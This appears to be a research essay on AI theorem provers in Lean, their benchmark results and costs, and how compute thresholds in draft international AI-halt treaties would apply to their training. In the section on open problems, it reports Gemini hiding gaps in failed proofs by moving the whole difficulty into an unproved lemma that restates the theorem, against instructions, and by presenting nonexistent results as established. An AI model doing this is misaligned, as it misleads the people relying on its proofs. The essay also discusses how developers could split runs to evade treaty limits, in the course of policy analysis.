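In V3.2's third step, the general model receives only a file of the specialist's answers. On-policy distillation instead requires running the specialist as a teacher, and the teacher must use the same tokens as the student. AlphaGeometry's language model could supply a file of proofs, but it could not be this kind of teacher because it uses its own notation. To stop both methods, an inspector would have to control copies of the specialist's parameters as well as its output.

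DeepSeek gives mathematics and programming as examples of the teachers' subjects and does not mention a teacher for Lean. The finished model is still a strong prover. For the 2025 Putnam, DeepSeek had V4 write solutions in ordinary language, discard those that failed its own review, and pass the rest as guidance to an agent working in Lean. This system scored 120 out of 120, and the strict checker Comparator accepted every proof.

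Google has published much less about its own approach. In July 2025 it announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Google said it had trained this version with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use more "theorem-proving data", among other kinds. Theorem proving therefore contributed to the training of a leading general model, but Google did not say how much it helped, whether the data was in Lean, or whether AlphaProof or another specialist prover had produced any of it.

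### Giving a general model a way to plan in Lean

The opposite route turns a general-purpose model into a prover without further training. *LEAP* (Kung, Song et al., 2026) does this with Gemini 3.1 Pro and tests it on 60 Olympiad-style problems that Lean experts translated by hand. The model alone solved 7 problems (11.7%) with 128 independent attempts at each. The paper describes this result as under 10%, but its own table comes to 7 problems. Inside the paper's system, the same model solved 42 problems (70%) with two runs at each.

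Much like Seed-Prover 1.5, LEAP writes an informal proof, turns it into a Lean plan, and has a language model review the plan's lemmas, but it uses one general model for every step. LEAP first tries to prove each theorem or lemma directly, and makes a plan only if that fails.

LEAP's main addition is a shared memory of lemmas. In an ordinary tree, two plans that need the same lemma sit on separate branches, and the prover has to prove it twice. LEAP stores each lemma once, as a node in a graph that any plan can link to. The model can also add lemmas that no current plan needs but that may be useful later. Before a plan is added, a program checks that it would not make any lemma depend on itself.

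Kung and colleagues ran several other systems on the same problems:

| System | Models it relies on | Solved, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 128 attempts | Specialist | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 attempts | General | 7 |
| Hilbert | Both | 13 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 20 |
| Aristotle | Includes a specialist | 29 |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | General | 34 |
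| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | General | 36 |
| LEAP | General | 42 |

Twelve of LEAP's 18 failures were in geometry, which is awkward to express in Lean. The other six were in hard combinatorics, where AlphaProof also failed in 2024.

The jump from 7 to 42 overstates the value of the design, because LEAP also used far more compute per attempt. On the 2025 Putnam, where it solved all 12 problems, it took over an hour per problem on average. The version without shared lemmas is a better comparison, and sharing lemmas raised the number of problems solved by 8. The evidence that the reviewer helps is weaker, since it comes from a single Putnam problem that LEAP failed eight times without the reviewer. In one of those failures, the model unfolded the definitions in a statement, folded them up again, and proposed the original statement as a new lemma.

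A smaller experiment isolates the effect of compiler feedback. On the 30 easier problems, Gemini solved 6 with 128 independent attempts and 11 with a single attempt that it could revise up to 20 times. The specialist Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 3 with independent attempts and 2 with revision. Kung and colleagues conclude that reading errors and revising a proof over many steps can matter as much as writing good Lean the first time. Specialists can also learn these skills, as Leanstral did.

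Gemini did not solve more problems in 128 attempts when it was given a correct informal proof to translate. At least on these problems, its difficulty was therefore in writing a long Lean proof without a mistake, which the compiler helps with, rather than in the mathematics. The result doesn't show that a model can learn Lean from general reasoning alone, because Gemini may have seen a great deal of Lean in training.

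### Open problems and the value of a complicated agent

Competition problems have known solutions, so researchers have also tried these systems on open problems. The largest such study, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026), attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, all already stated in Lean, and solved 9. It also used Gemini to translate 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean, and proved 44 of them.

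One of the nine, Erdős problem 125, concerns two sets of numbers. The first contains the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 3, such as 1, 3, 4 and 9. The second is the same for base 4, such as 1, 4, 5 and 16. The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums of a number from each set always make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N, however large N is. The agent proved that they don't, using powers of 3 and powers of 4 that nearly coincide.

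The study compared four agents, all built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The simplest edits a Lean file, reads the compiler's errors, and writes down what it has learned before each new round. The second can also send unproved lemmas to AlphaProof. The third runs ten copies that share their partial proofs. A cheaper Gemini model compares these partial proofs in pairs for plausibility, clarity and novelty to produce chess-style ratings, and the more promising ones get more attention. The fourth agent combines the features of the second and third, and it made the original attempt on all 353 problems.

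AlphaProof and Gemini divided the work sensibly in the published example from problem 125. Gemini wrote a plan with four lemmas, and AlphaProof proved three of them. Gemini assessed the fourth as too large and split it into pieces, all of which AlphaProof then proved.

But Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran the simplest agent on the nine solved problems, and it solved all of them. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the simplest agent with smaller Gemini models solved any. In these tests, success required the large general-purpose model but not AlphaProof. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the simplest agent on two of the hardest problems, 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on the others they compared in detail. Adding only AlphaProof to the simplest agent clearly improved efficiency on just two of six problems. Computing for AlphaProof cost about $60 per problem.

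The choice of problems favours the full agent because it had already solved all nine. The simple agent might have solved some of the other 344, which the comparison did not include.

Lean also helped expose gaps in failed proofs. In the best partial proofs of unsolved problems, Gemini often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem, even when instructed not to. In other cases, it presented a missing lemma as an established result when no such result existed. A human reader could miss either gap in a long written proof.

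The two success rates, 2.5% for Erdős problems and 8.9% for the OEIS, measure different things. Gemini had selected the OEIS conjectures partly because they looked suitable for automated proof and were not famous. *OEIS Open* (2026), a later benchmark of such conjectures, warns that most have probably received little attention. For 47% of them, the sequence's OEIS entry has no links or references.

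The price of a few hundred dollars per Erdős problem also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five models on 68 open problems, chosen in advance for their interest and difficulty, and allowed each model up to $300 per problem. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. At Astra's rate, a solution costs about $10,000, including the failed attempts.

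### How much a simple loop can do

The simplest agent's success raised the question of whether elaborate workflows are worth building. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a deliberately plain system. The model edits one Lean file and receives errors and remaining goals after every change. It can search Mathlib or test a fragment of a proof at any time. A separate program checks each proof the model submits. If the check fails, a language model summarizes the progress so far and the lessons from failed attempts, and the work continues until a proof passes or the money runs out. Nothing in the program tells the model to split a theorem into lemmas.

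Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 12 of the 2025 Putnam problems in this loop, for about $7 each. It had also solved all 12 in LEAP, so they did not require the graph of lemmas. On five of the Erdős problems, a single long run with the same model succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average of $121 per success, compared with 76% at $317 for the full agent of Tsoukalas and colleagues. The plain loop failed on Problem 125, where Lean ran out of time in all sixteen runs. LEAP, which also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, proved that problem and the other eight. A more structured workflow may therefore still help on a few of the hardest problems, but across 707 benchmark problems Moalla and colleagues found only two that a specialized workflow solved and theirs did not.

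With GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the loop also settled eight of 236 problems that a public collection listed as open. It found faulty statements in the collection, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a necessary assumption. The model gave a short proof that this version was false.

A plain loop can still perform poorly. With the same Gemini 3 Flash model and $20 limit per problem, Moalla and colleagues' loop solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems, while the minimal agent of Requena and colleagues solved 18. The minimal agent rewrites the complete proof after each round of errors, and 42% of its failed compilations came from trying to import a library file that did not exist. Moalla and colleagues' loop loads all of Mathlib in advance, which prevents this error. Without search or testing tools, its score fell to 49.

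The number of problems solved also depended on how often the model stopped to summarize. It solved 50 when it summarized after every step, 72 with ten steps between summaries, and 60 with 200, because very long histories made it work less well. None of these changes involves mathematics, yet they affect the score as much as a new model might, so a benchmark result reported for a model always partly reflects the software around it.

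### Specialists and generalists at the same price

PutnamBench is the best place to compare the two kinds of model on cost, since several developers have run nearly all of its 672 problems and published what they spent:

| System | Kind of model | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5 | Specialist | 587 | about $4 |
| Goedel-Architect with DeepSeek V4 Flash | General, in a fixed workflow | 597 | $1.47 |
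| Plain loop with DeepSeek V4 Flash | General | 598 | $1.08 |
| Plain loop with Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 642 | $6.32 |
| Plain loop with GPT-5.5, extra attempts on two problems | General | 672 | $17.86 |
| Aleph Prover | Fixed workflow | 672 | about $74 |

The Leanstral figures come from Mistral AI, and the others come from Moalla and colleagues, who calculated some of the costs from published prices and token counts. Mistral AI gives a slightly lower cost for Aleph Prover, $54 to $68.

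An inexpensive open general-purpose model therefore solved 11 more problems than the specialist at roughly a quarter of the cost. A change in prices could erase a difference of a dollar or two, but the gap on harder problems is more convincing. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or beyond the level of a doctoral exam, Leanstral solved 34. The plain loop solved 43 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, with a limit of $14.35 per problem, and 90 with GPT-5.6 Sol, with a limit of $38.

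In one of these comparisons, AlphaProof had solved 50 of 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. V4 Flash matched that for less than an estimated 30 cents per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78.

General models may have seen solutions to old Putnam problems during training, which would inflate their scores. The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad avoids this because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol before the competition. The model solved all six problems in the plain loop for about $8 each. Axiom's AxiomProver also solved all six, but the company has not reported the cost.

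A buyer can use these results to choose a system, but they don't prove that broad training is the better way to make a prover. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than AlphaProof, and its developer may have spent vastly more on training it. A fair test would compare two copies of the same base model, one given Lean training and the other general training, with equal compute. None of these studies did that. The specialists do have one practical advantage in being smaller. Leanstral uses 6 billion of its parameters for each token, compared with 13 billion for V4 Flash.

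A model labelled "general-purpose" can also have had a good deal of specialized training. Jiang and colleagues treat general models, mathematical models, reasoning models and formal provers as overlapping categories, so a single system can belong to several. A model trained on Lean among many other tasks is still general-purpose, but its Lean scores may owe a lot to the Lean training.

### The models behind the proofs of 2026

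The year's most important proofs came mainly from developers of general-purpose models, who have disclosed a fair amount about how they used the models but very little about how they trained them.

In October, OpenAI published a large collection of results on open problems. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, attributes them to "an internal frontier model" and says the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also released Lean versions of many of the proofs, ten summaries of the model's reasoning, and statistics on how many problems the model had attempted. The announcement contains nothing about training. Torres (2026), in *No. 035* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that there were 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

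OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations took a much larger effort, with about 10,000 agents exchanging millions of messages over 88 hours, according to Moalla and colleagues. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof does not depend on the written proof, but a reader who wants to know why the theorem is true cannot assume that Lean checked the written argument.

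The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, came from months of work by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, who used his own expertise to guide Claude. He released no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Whatever else went into Claude's training, the proof depended on a great deal of existing human mathematics, much of which nobody had already formalized in Lean.

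Anthropic also formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. Its November 2026 post *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* describes dozens of agents writing the proof in 11 days under one researcher. They translated a known proof into Lean rather than finding a new one.

Companies that build dedicated proving systems have also had successes. Axiom, which formalized the classification of finite simple groups in October, had earlier used AxiomProver to prove Fel's conjecture, an open problem in algebra. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists this result and describes Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, as a fine-tuned proof-search model combined with tree search and informal reasoning. AxiomProver and Aristotle have also formalized solutions to open Erdős problems. Aristotle is therefore a clear example of a specialist prover still used for research.

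For OpenAI's internal model and for Claude, the public record doesn't show whether the developers used Lean rewards, proofs from a specialist prover, or neither, so any claim about whether AlphaProof's method contributed to these proofs is a guess. The record does show that both were general-purpose models or closely related ones, and that people applied them to mathematics without first turning them into dedicated provers.

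### Silver and Sutton's "Era of Experience"

In April 2025, before most of these results, David Silver and Richard Sutton wrote the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Silver led the work on AlphaGo and helped develop AlphaProof, and Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. They argue that AI systems trained to imitate people are approaching a limit, because human data runs out and contains only what people already know. To go further, they say, a system has to act and learn from the consequences.

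AlphaProof is one of Silver and Sutton's main examples. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million more by working with Lean. Silver and Sutton expect the same approach to work far outside mathematics, with rewards from measurements of the world. For example, a health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor could learn from exam results. The user would help choose which measurements count and could correct the system when it pursued them badly.

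The essay extends Sutton's view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Moalla and colleagues designed their experiments to test that view, and their results mostly support it. Hand-designed workflows lost most of their advantage as general models improved. But the experiments varied the software around models that were already trained, so they provide little evidence about whether experience or human data made those models good. Moalla and colleagues also note that people designed the tools in their loop, and that the quality of those tools made a large difference.

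AlphaProof's experience arguably depended more on people than the figure of 100 million suggests, since its training statements were translations of problems that people had written. Silver and Sutton accept that human data provides a useful start, so this doesn't refute them. But it makes AlphaProof poor evidence for learning in a field where nobody has supplied the problems or the checker.

The quality of the reward is a more serious problem. Lean is hard to fool, but a system could raise exam results or lower a heart rate without improving what those measures are meant to track. Silver and Sutton answer that users can notice when this happens and adjust the reward. That could work for a fitness plan, where the user sees the results within weeks, but it is less convincing for a research plan or a public policy, where the harm may take years to appear.

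The third objection is that, since the essay was published, knowledge from human text has turned out to matter more than the essay's emphasis would suggest. AlphaProof on its own solved none of the nine Erdős problems, while a general model with a compiler solved them all. If experience alone led to general ability, you might expect AlphaProof's descendants to have led the way in research mathematics. The Riemann proof also drew on decades of human work that a system limited to formal proofs would have had trouble reaching.

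Defenders of the essay can reasonably reply that today's general models also learn from experience. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on R1-Zero and each of V4's specialists. On this reading, the general models overtook AlphaProof because they combined its kind of training with much broader knowledge.

That reply is persuasive for learning from checked attempts, which has now worked in many models and several fields. It doesn't support the stronger idea that mastering mathematics in Lean is a path to general intelligence. The general models got their breadth from pretraining and from practice in many fields, and the evidence shows that gains from mathematics-only training shrink quickly outside programming and science. The developers could test the same model on the same open problems before and after its reinforcement learning, which would help to show how much of the 2026 proofs came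 from experience and how much from human text.

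## How proof training measures against compute limits

AlphaProof has only 3 billion parameters, but its main training probably took more computation than MIRI's draft treaty would allow in a single run. The first AlphaGeometry would probably fall below all of the treaty's limits. Whether many other provers would exceed them depends on how computation is counted, especially whether failed attempts count and whether a prover's total includes the training of the model it started from.

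### The limits in the drafts

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the full text of MIRI's draft. It treats training runs as follows:

| Size of the run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Legal with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
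| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Illegal |

Post-training means any training run after pretraining, and any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. For a run in the monitored range, the developer has to hand over the training code, open the data to supervised inspection and estimate the total FLOP. The run can't start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing.

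MIRI repeated the same three limits in May 2026, and Scher and colleagues published a conference version of the draft in July. A related draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It also uses these numbers, but under it, 30 days with no response from the authority counts as approval.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement limits training compute. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can measure that until a model exists. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars and uses about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, which was roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and that the rules for counting FLOP are still ambiguous in places.

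Other proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found four with numerical limits: MIRI's, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023).

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²² | 10²⁴ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | 10²⁵ |
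| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |

### Three ways to count

A rule of thumb puts pretraining compute at 6 × parameters × tokens operations. For each token, the model uses two operations per parameter to process it and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Generating text skips the adjustments, so a rollout takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations.

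The token count has to include every repetition. Hubert and colleagues pretrained AlphaProof's network on a collection of 300 billion tokens, repeated about 50 times. The encoder, which reads, processed about 12 trillion tokens, and the decoder, which writes, about 3 trillion. Passing all 15 trillion through all 3 billion parameters would take 6 × 3 billion × 15 trillion, or 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Each token went through only one part of the network, so the true figure is probably about half that, which is still well inside the monitored range. Counting the collection only once would give 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, too little to need a report.

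The third method starts from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilization.

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the program achieves. This formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how developers should count training computation under the EU's AI Act. The Commission accepts either approach if the developer believes the result is within 30% of the actual amount.

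For pretraining, the methods should roughly agree. In reinforcement learning they can differ greatly, because a formula that covers only the tokens a model learns from leaves out the attempts that taught it nothing. Suppose a prover with 7 billion parameters makes 1,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each, and 10 of them succeed:

| Training rule | Generating the attempts | Updating the parameters |
|---|---|---|
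| Expert iteration, which learns from the 10 successes | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 0.04 × 10¹⁶ |
| GRPO, which learns from all 1,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ |

Counting the compute used to generate proof attempts raises the GRPO total by a third and multiplies the expert iteration total by 34. A treaty that counted only parameter updates would therefore favour provers like AlphaProof, which search extensively and learn from a small part of what they find.

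MIRI's draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, and it lists reinforcement learning and self-play as examples. The natural reading includes the compute used to generate proof attempts, though the definition doesn't mention it. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) already counts this way, with FLOP estimates that cover both generating responses and training on them.

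### AlphaProof's total

Hubert and colleagues report AlphaProof's computation in days of work by one TPU, and they name the chip for the main training as the v6e. According to Google Cloud's *TPU v6e*, its peak speed is 918 trillion operations per second in bf16, a common 16-bit number format. The main training took about 80,000 TPU days, so the most it could have used in that format is

80,000 × 86,400 × 918 × 10¹² = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

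No program runs at peak speed for weeks, and Hubert and colleagues don't report utilization, so the table uses two plausible values for each stage. The estimates for translating problems into Lean are also based on v6e chips, which is an assumption because the paper doesn't specify the chips for that stage.

| Stage | TPU days | At 10% | At 40% | At peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Mathlib | 10 | 7.9 × 10¹⁹ | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
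| Translating problems into Lean | 100,000 | 7.9 × 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Main training | 80,000 | 6.3 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Test-time training, per problem | 500 | 4.0 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10²² | 4.0 × 10²² |

AlphaProof's main training passes the 10²⁴ FLOP limit if utilization was above 16%. Large pretraining runs often reach 40%, but AlphaProof's utilization may well have been lower, because its chips had to generate tactics in small pieces and Lean had to run each one. Such delays can be long in other kinds of reinforcement learning too: in the worst case in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which involved software engineering tasks, each check took 41 seconds and 19% of the rollouts failed. *It's All Training* (2026), which describes models trained entirely on generated data, assumes 20% utilization for its own computing. At 20%, AlphaProof's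 main training comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the limit.

The compute count also depends on the number format. The v6e can perform 1,836 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, twice its 16-bit speed. MIRI's draft counts the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the format used, whichever is higher. If AlphaProof's search used 8-bit arithmetic, its total could be larger than the 16-bit estimate.

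The compute figure is much lower if only parameter updates count. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, the main training took a million steps of 4,096 examples each. If every proof state filled 1,024 tokens and every tactic 64, the maximum lengths listed for earlier stages, the updates would have taken about 8 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 3% of the main training's estimated total at 40% utilization, and the run would then be legal with monitoring.

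The gap matters more under the draft's limit on post-training, which is 10²³ FLOP rather than 10²⁴. That limit would apply under the draft's definition because AlphaProof's main training came after pretraining. The run would exceed it at any utilization above 1.6%, while the updates alone would stay just under it. However, Scher and colleagues say in their notes that they intended this limit for models that already existed when the treaty took effect. Negotiators would have to decide whether it also covers a new prover.

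AlphaProof's main training and problem translation together come to 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization, which is below the training limits in all of the looser proposals. But *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also require a licence for processing speeds above 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP per second respectively. Hubert and colleagues describe the main training as equivalent to 4,000 TPUs running for 20 days. A cluster of that size has a peak speed of 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so it would probably need a licence under both proposals.

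### Whether making the problems counts as training

The translation stage used more chip time than the main training, so excluding it removes more than half of AlphaProof's total. MIRI's definition seems to exclude it, because writing Lean statements doesn't change any model's parameters. (Fine-tuning the translator does, but that would be a separate training run.)

However, a rollout is also generated data. AlphaProof already separates the machines that search for proofs from the learner that updates the network. If generating data were exempt, a developer could call the search "data generation" and report only the learner's 8 × 10²² FLOP. A rule that counts rollouts but not other generated data would need a precise boundary between them, and expert iteration has no obvious one.

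The European Commission avoids this by including both for the most powerful class of models. Developers must count the computation used to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. For AlphaProof, this would include the 80 million translated statements and the failed proof attempts. It would exclude failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discarded, so some of the 100,000 TPU days might not count.

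The same guidelines exempt publicly accessible generated data, partly because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. That makes sense for a developer who downloads a file of unknown origin, but in a halt the exemption would reward publishing generated data. If Google released the 80 million statements, developers of later provers could use them without adding the compute that generated them to their own training totals.

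Aguirre would trace the computation much further back. His definition of training compute includes data preparation and any earlier computation that could have affected the result, stopping only where a person has made a significant change to the input. AlphaProof's total would include the training of the Gemini model that translated its problems. Google hasn't published that model's training compute, but it probably exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP by itself. This rule is hard to evade, but it would make almost any prover that learned from a large model's output illegal under MIRI's limit, however little proof training it received.

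When several models train on the same generated data, developers need a way to divide the compute used to generate it. *It's All Training* reports about 10,800 GPU hours for generating text and 4,900 for training, and it divides the compute for the final dataset among the four models trained on it. If ten provers shared AlphaProof's translated problems, the same method would assign each one about 3 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilization. A developer could therefore make every run look smaller by training more models on the same data.

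### One theorem can need a report

AlphaProof's longest test-time training used an average of 500 TPU days per problem. At 40% utilization, that is 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, enough to require approval under MIRI's draft. Below about 25% utilization, it would not require approval. The shorter runs, at 50 TPU days, would not require approval even at full utilization.

Ordinary search doesn't change the parameters, so the draft wouldn't treat it as training, however long it lasted. A mathematician could use 500 TPU days to search for a proof without filing a report, but would need two governments' approval to use the same amount of computation to train on variants of the theorem. If the proofs found by the search later became training data, the computation used to find them might count as training.

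How the limits apply to the 500-day figure also depends on what counts as a single run. Hubert and colleagues trained on many benchmark problems together and divided the total computation by the number of problems. For the 258 past Olympiad problems, 500 TPU days each comes to 129,000 TPU days, or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization, which is more than AlphaProof's main training. This work would be legal with approval if each problem counted as a separate run, but illegal if they all counted as one. Training on seven problems together would be enough to exceed the 10²³ limit on post-training.

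A small laboratory could do the work on one problem without being monitored. MIRI's draft requires monitoring for clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 17 v6e TPUs. A cluster of 17 TPUs could complete 500 TPU days in about a month. The developer would still have to report the run, but inspectors would have no routine way to notice if it didn't.

### AlphaGeometry and other small provers

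AlphaGeometry's language model started from scratch, so it has no base model to account for. The published descriptions of its size and data allow a rough estimate. It has 151 million parameters and trained on 100 million generated theorems. If each theorem and its proof took 1,000 tokens, one pass through the data would use

6 × 151 million × 100 billion = 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Training could make 110 passes over all the data before reaching 10²² FLOP. Fifty passes, the number in AlphaProof's pretraining, would take about 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

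Generating the theorems took three days on 100,000 ordinary processors. Even at a generous 100 billion operations per second each, that adds only 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, and the total is still below the monitored threshold. This work probably wouldn't count anyway, because it involved no neural network.

AlphaGeometry 2 is closer to the limit. Its largest model has 3.3 billion parameters, and its developers generated 300 million theorems. At the same assumed 1,000 tokens per theorem, one training pass takes about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so training for a second pass would require approval.

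A small Lean prover can also stay within the free range. NanoProof solved half of miniF2F with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute, or less than about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The limits would therefore allow useful research on provers, though those provers would perform much worse than AlphaProof.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the model underneath

The larger DeepSeek-Prover-V2 started from the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3. That base model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its pretraining therefore took about

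6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would overstate the figure by a factor of 18. If this total counts toward a prover's compute, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was over MIRI's limit before it trained on any Lean proofs.

If the base model's compute isn't counted, whether the proof training crosses a limit depends on the number of attempts. DeepSeek hasn't published a FLOP total for this training, but we can roughly estimate the compute per attempt. The prover's proofs with written reasoning averaged 6,752 tokens. Generating one and training on it takes about 8 × 37 billion × 6,752 operations, or 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. At that rate, the proof training would need approval after about 5 million attempts and become illegal after about 50 million. For comparison, DeepSeek made about 5.3 million attempts when it trained R1-Zero, although many of those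 were longer.

The published rules differ on which total to use. The European Commission counts the computation used to produce existing parameters when a developer builds them into a new model. Aguirre's rule would do the same. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the computation in a project except what went into open resources that already existed. DeepSeek-V3 is open, so its pretraining wouldn't count under that recommendation.

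MIRI's draft also excludes older base models because many of their parameters are already public, and Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using them. Limiting further training of these models to 10²³ FLOP would at least prevent large changes. A model trained after the treaty took effect would have to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP.

This exclusion would, strangely, restrict a prover with narrow abilities more than one with broad abilities. A developer could legally turn DeepSeek-V3, which can already discuss law and write software, into a strong prover with a modest amount of Lean training, because most of the model's computation took place before the treaty. Repeating AlphaProof's main training from its original network, whose abilities were mostly limited to code and mathematics, would be illegal, assuming 40% utilization.

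An existing copy of AlphaProof could also receive further training, but only up to about 3,150 TPU days at 40% utilization, or 4% of its original main training. The draft's articles on definitions and training limits don't specify whether successive runs on the same model count together toward the limit. If they don't, a developer could match AlphaProof's main training with 26 separate runs, each just under 10²³ FLOP, provided the inspectors approved every one.

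## Whether mathematics-only training is narrow by data, purpose and capability

A compute limit treats a prover like any other model of the same size, so an exemption for mathematics would need a different criterion. Drafters and legislators have considered training data, purpose, outputs, capabilities, and whether the methods behind a model would also improve general-purpose models. AlphaGeometry is narrow by all of these criteria. AlphaProof and provers built on general-purpose models are narrow by some but not others, so a halt could permit or ban the same prover depending on the criterion.

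### Carve-outs in MIRI's draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no exemption for mathematics. Its articles on training and research don't mention the subject, and Article II defines 20 terms, but not "narrow" or "general-purpose". The developer of a theorem prover would need a carve-out under Article IV, whose examples include self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical body, could judge other activities safe enough to qualify. With a carve-out, a developer could train above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or expect approval by default between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

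This draft requires no vote on a carve-out, but the United States and China could each veto one. *Article IV* of the related treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It instead requires a two-thirds majority of the Executive Council, which has 15 members according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. If the Director-General considered theorem proving safe, ten members could therefore exempt it over American or Chinese objections.

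The listed examples are activities rather than kinds of model, so a developer's purpose would matter a lot. Someone who wants only proofs could ask for a carve-out even if the prover started from a general-purpose model. But a harmless purpose does not excuse a run that has broken the limits. If nobody authorized the run, members are to assume under Article II that its aim was superintelligence.

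Article VIII restricts research, whatever its size. It allows work on specific applications such as scientific discovery, which could easily include mathematics, provided the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities towards superintelligence. It restricts better training methods for general-purpose systems if the methods would make those systems significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train. Suppose a team invents a new reinforcement learning rule and tests it only on Lean proofs. If the rule would also greatly improve a chatbot, the research is probably restricted, even though the team never trained one. A team could therefore be allowed to train a prover with existing methods but not to look for better ones.

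The technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled (monitored) or banned. Member countries could not let anyone fund, publish or teach banned research. Researchers could ask in advance how the rules apply to a project. American and Chinese auditors could work inside organizations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research, and a prover team that uses reinforcement learning fits that description well.

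Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, which Scher and colleagues leave to the technical body. Their definition of frontier methods includes reinforcement learning algorithms and data generation, two of AlphaProof's main components. It excludes prompting, which doesn't change a model's parameters. Running an existing general-purpose model in a proof-writing loop would therefore need no exemption, even though such loops now outperform specialist provers. Designing a much better loop might still violate the ban, because the notes on Article VIII extend it to advances in inference, the running of a finished model.

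### Aguirre, *A Narrow Path* and Amodei

Aguirre's test in *Keep the Future Human* is mainly about capability. His greatest concern is AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and his rules get stricter as a system has more of the three. A specialist prover is highly intelligent in one field, but it has little generality, and little autonomy because it acts only inside Lean. It would face light rules as long as it stayed under his compute limits. A general-purpose model that works on proofs for days with files and a command line arguably has all three.

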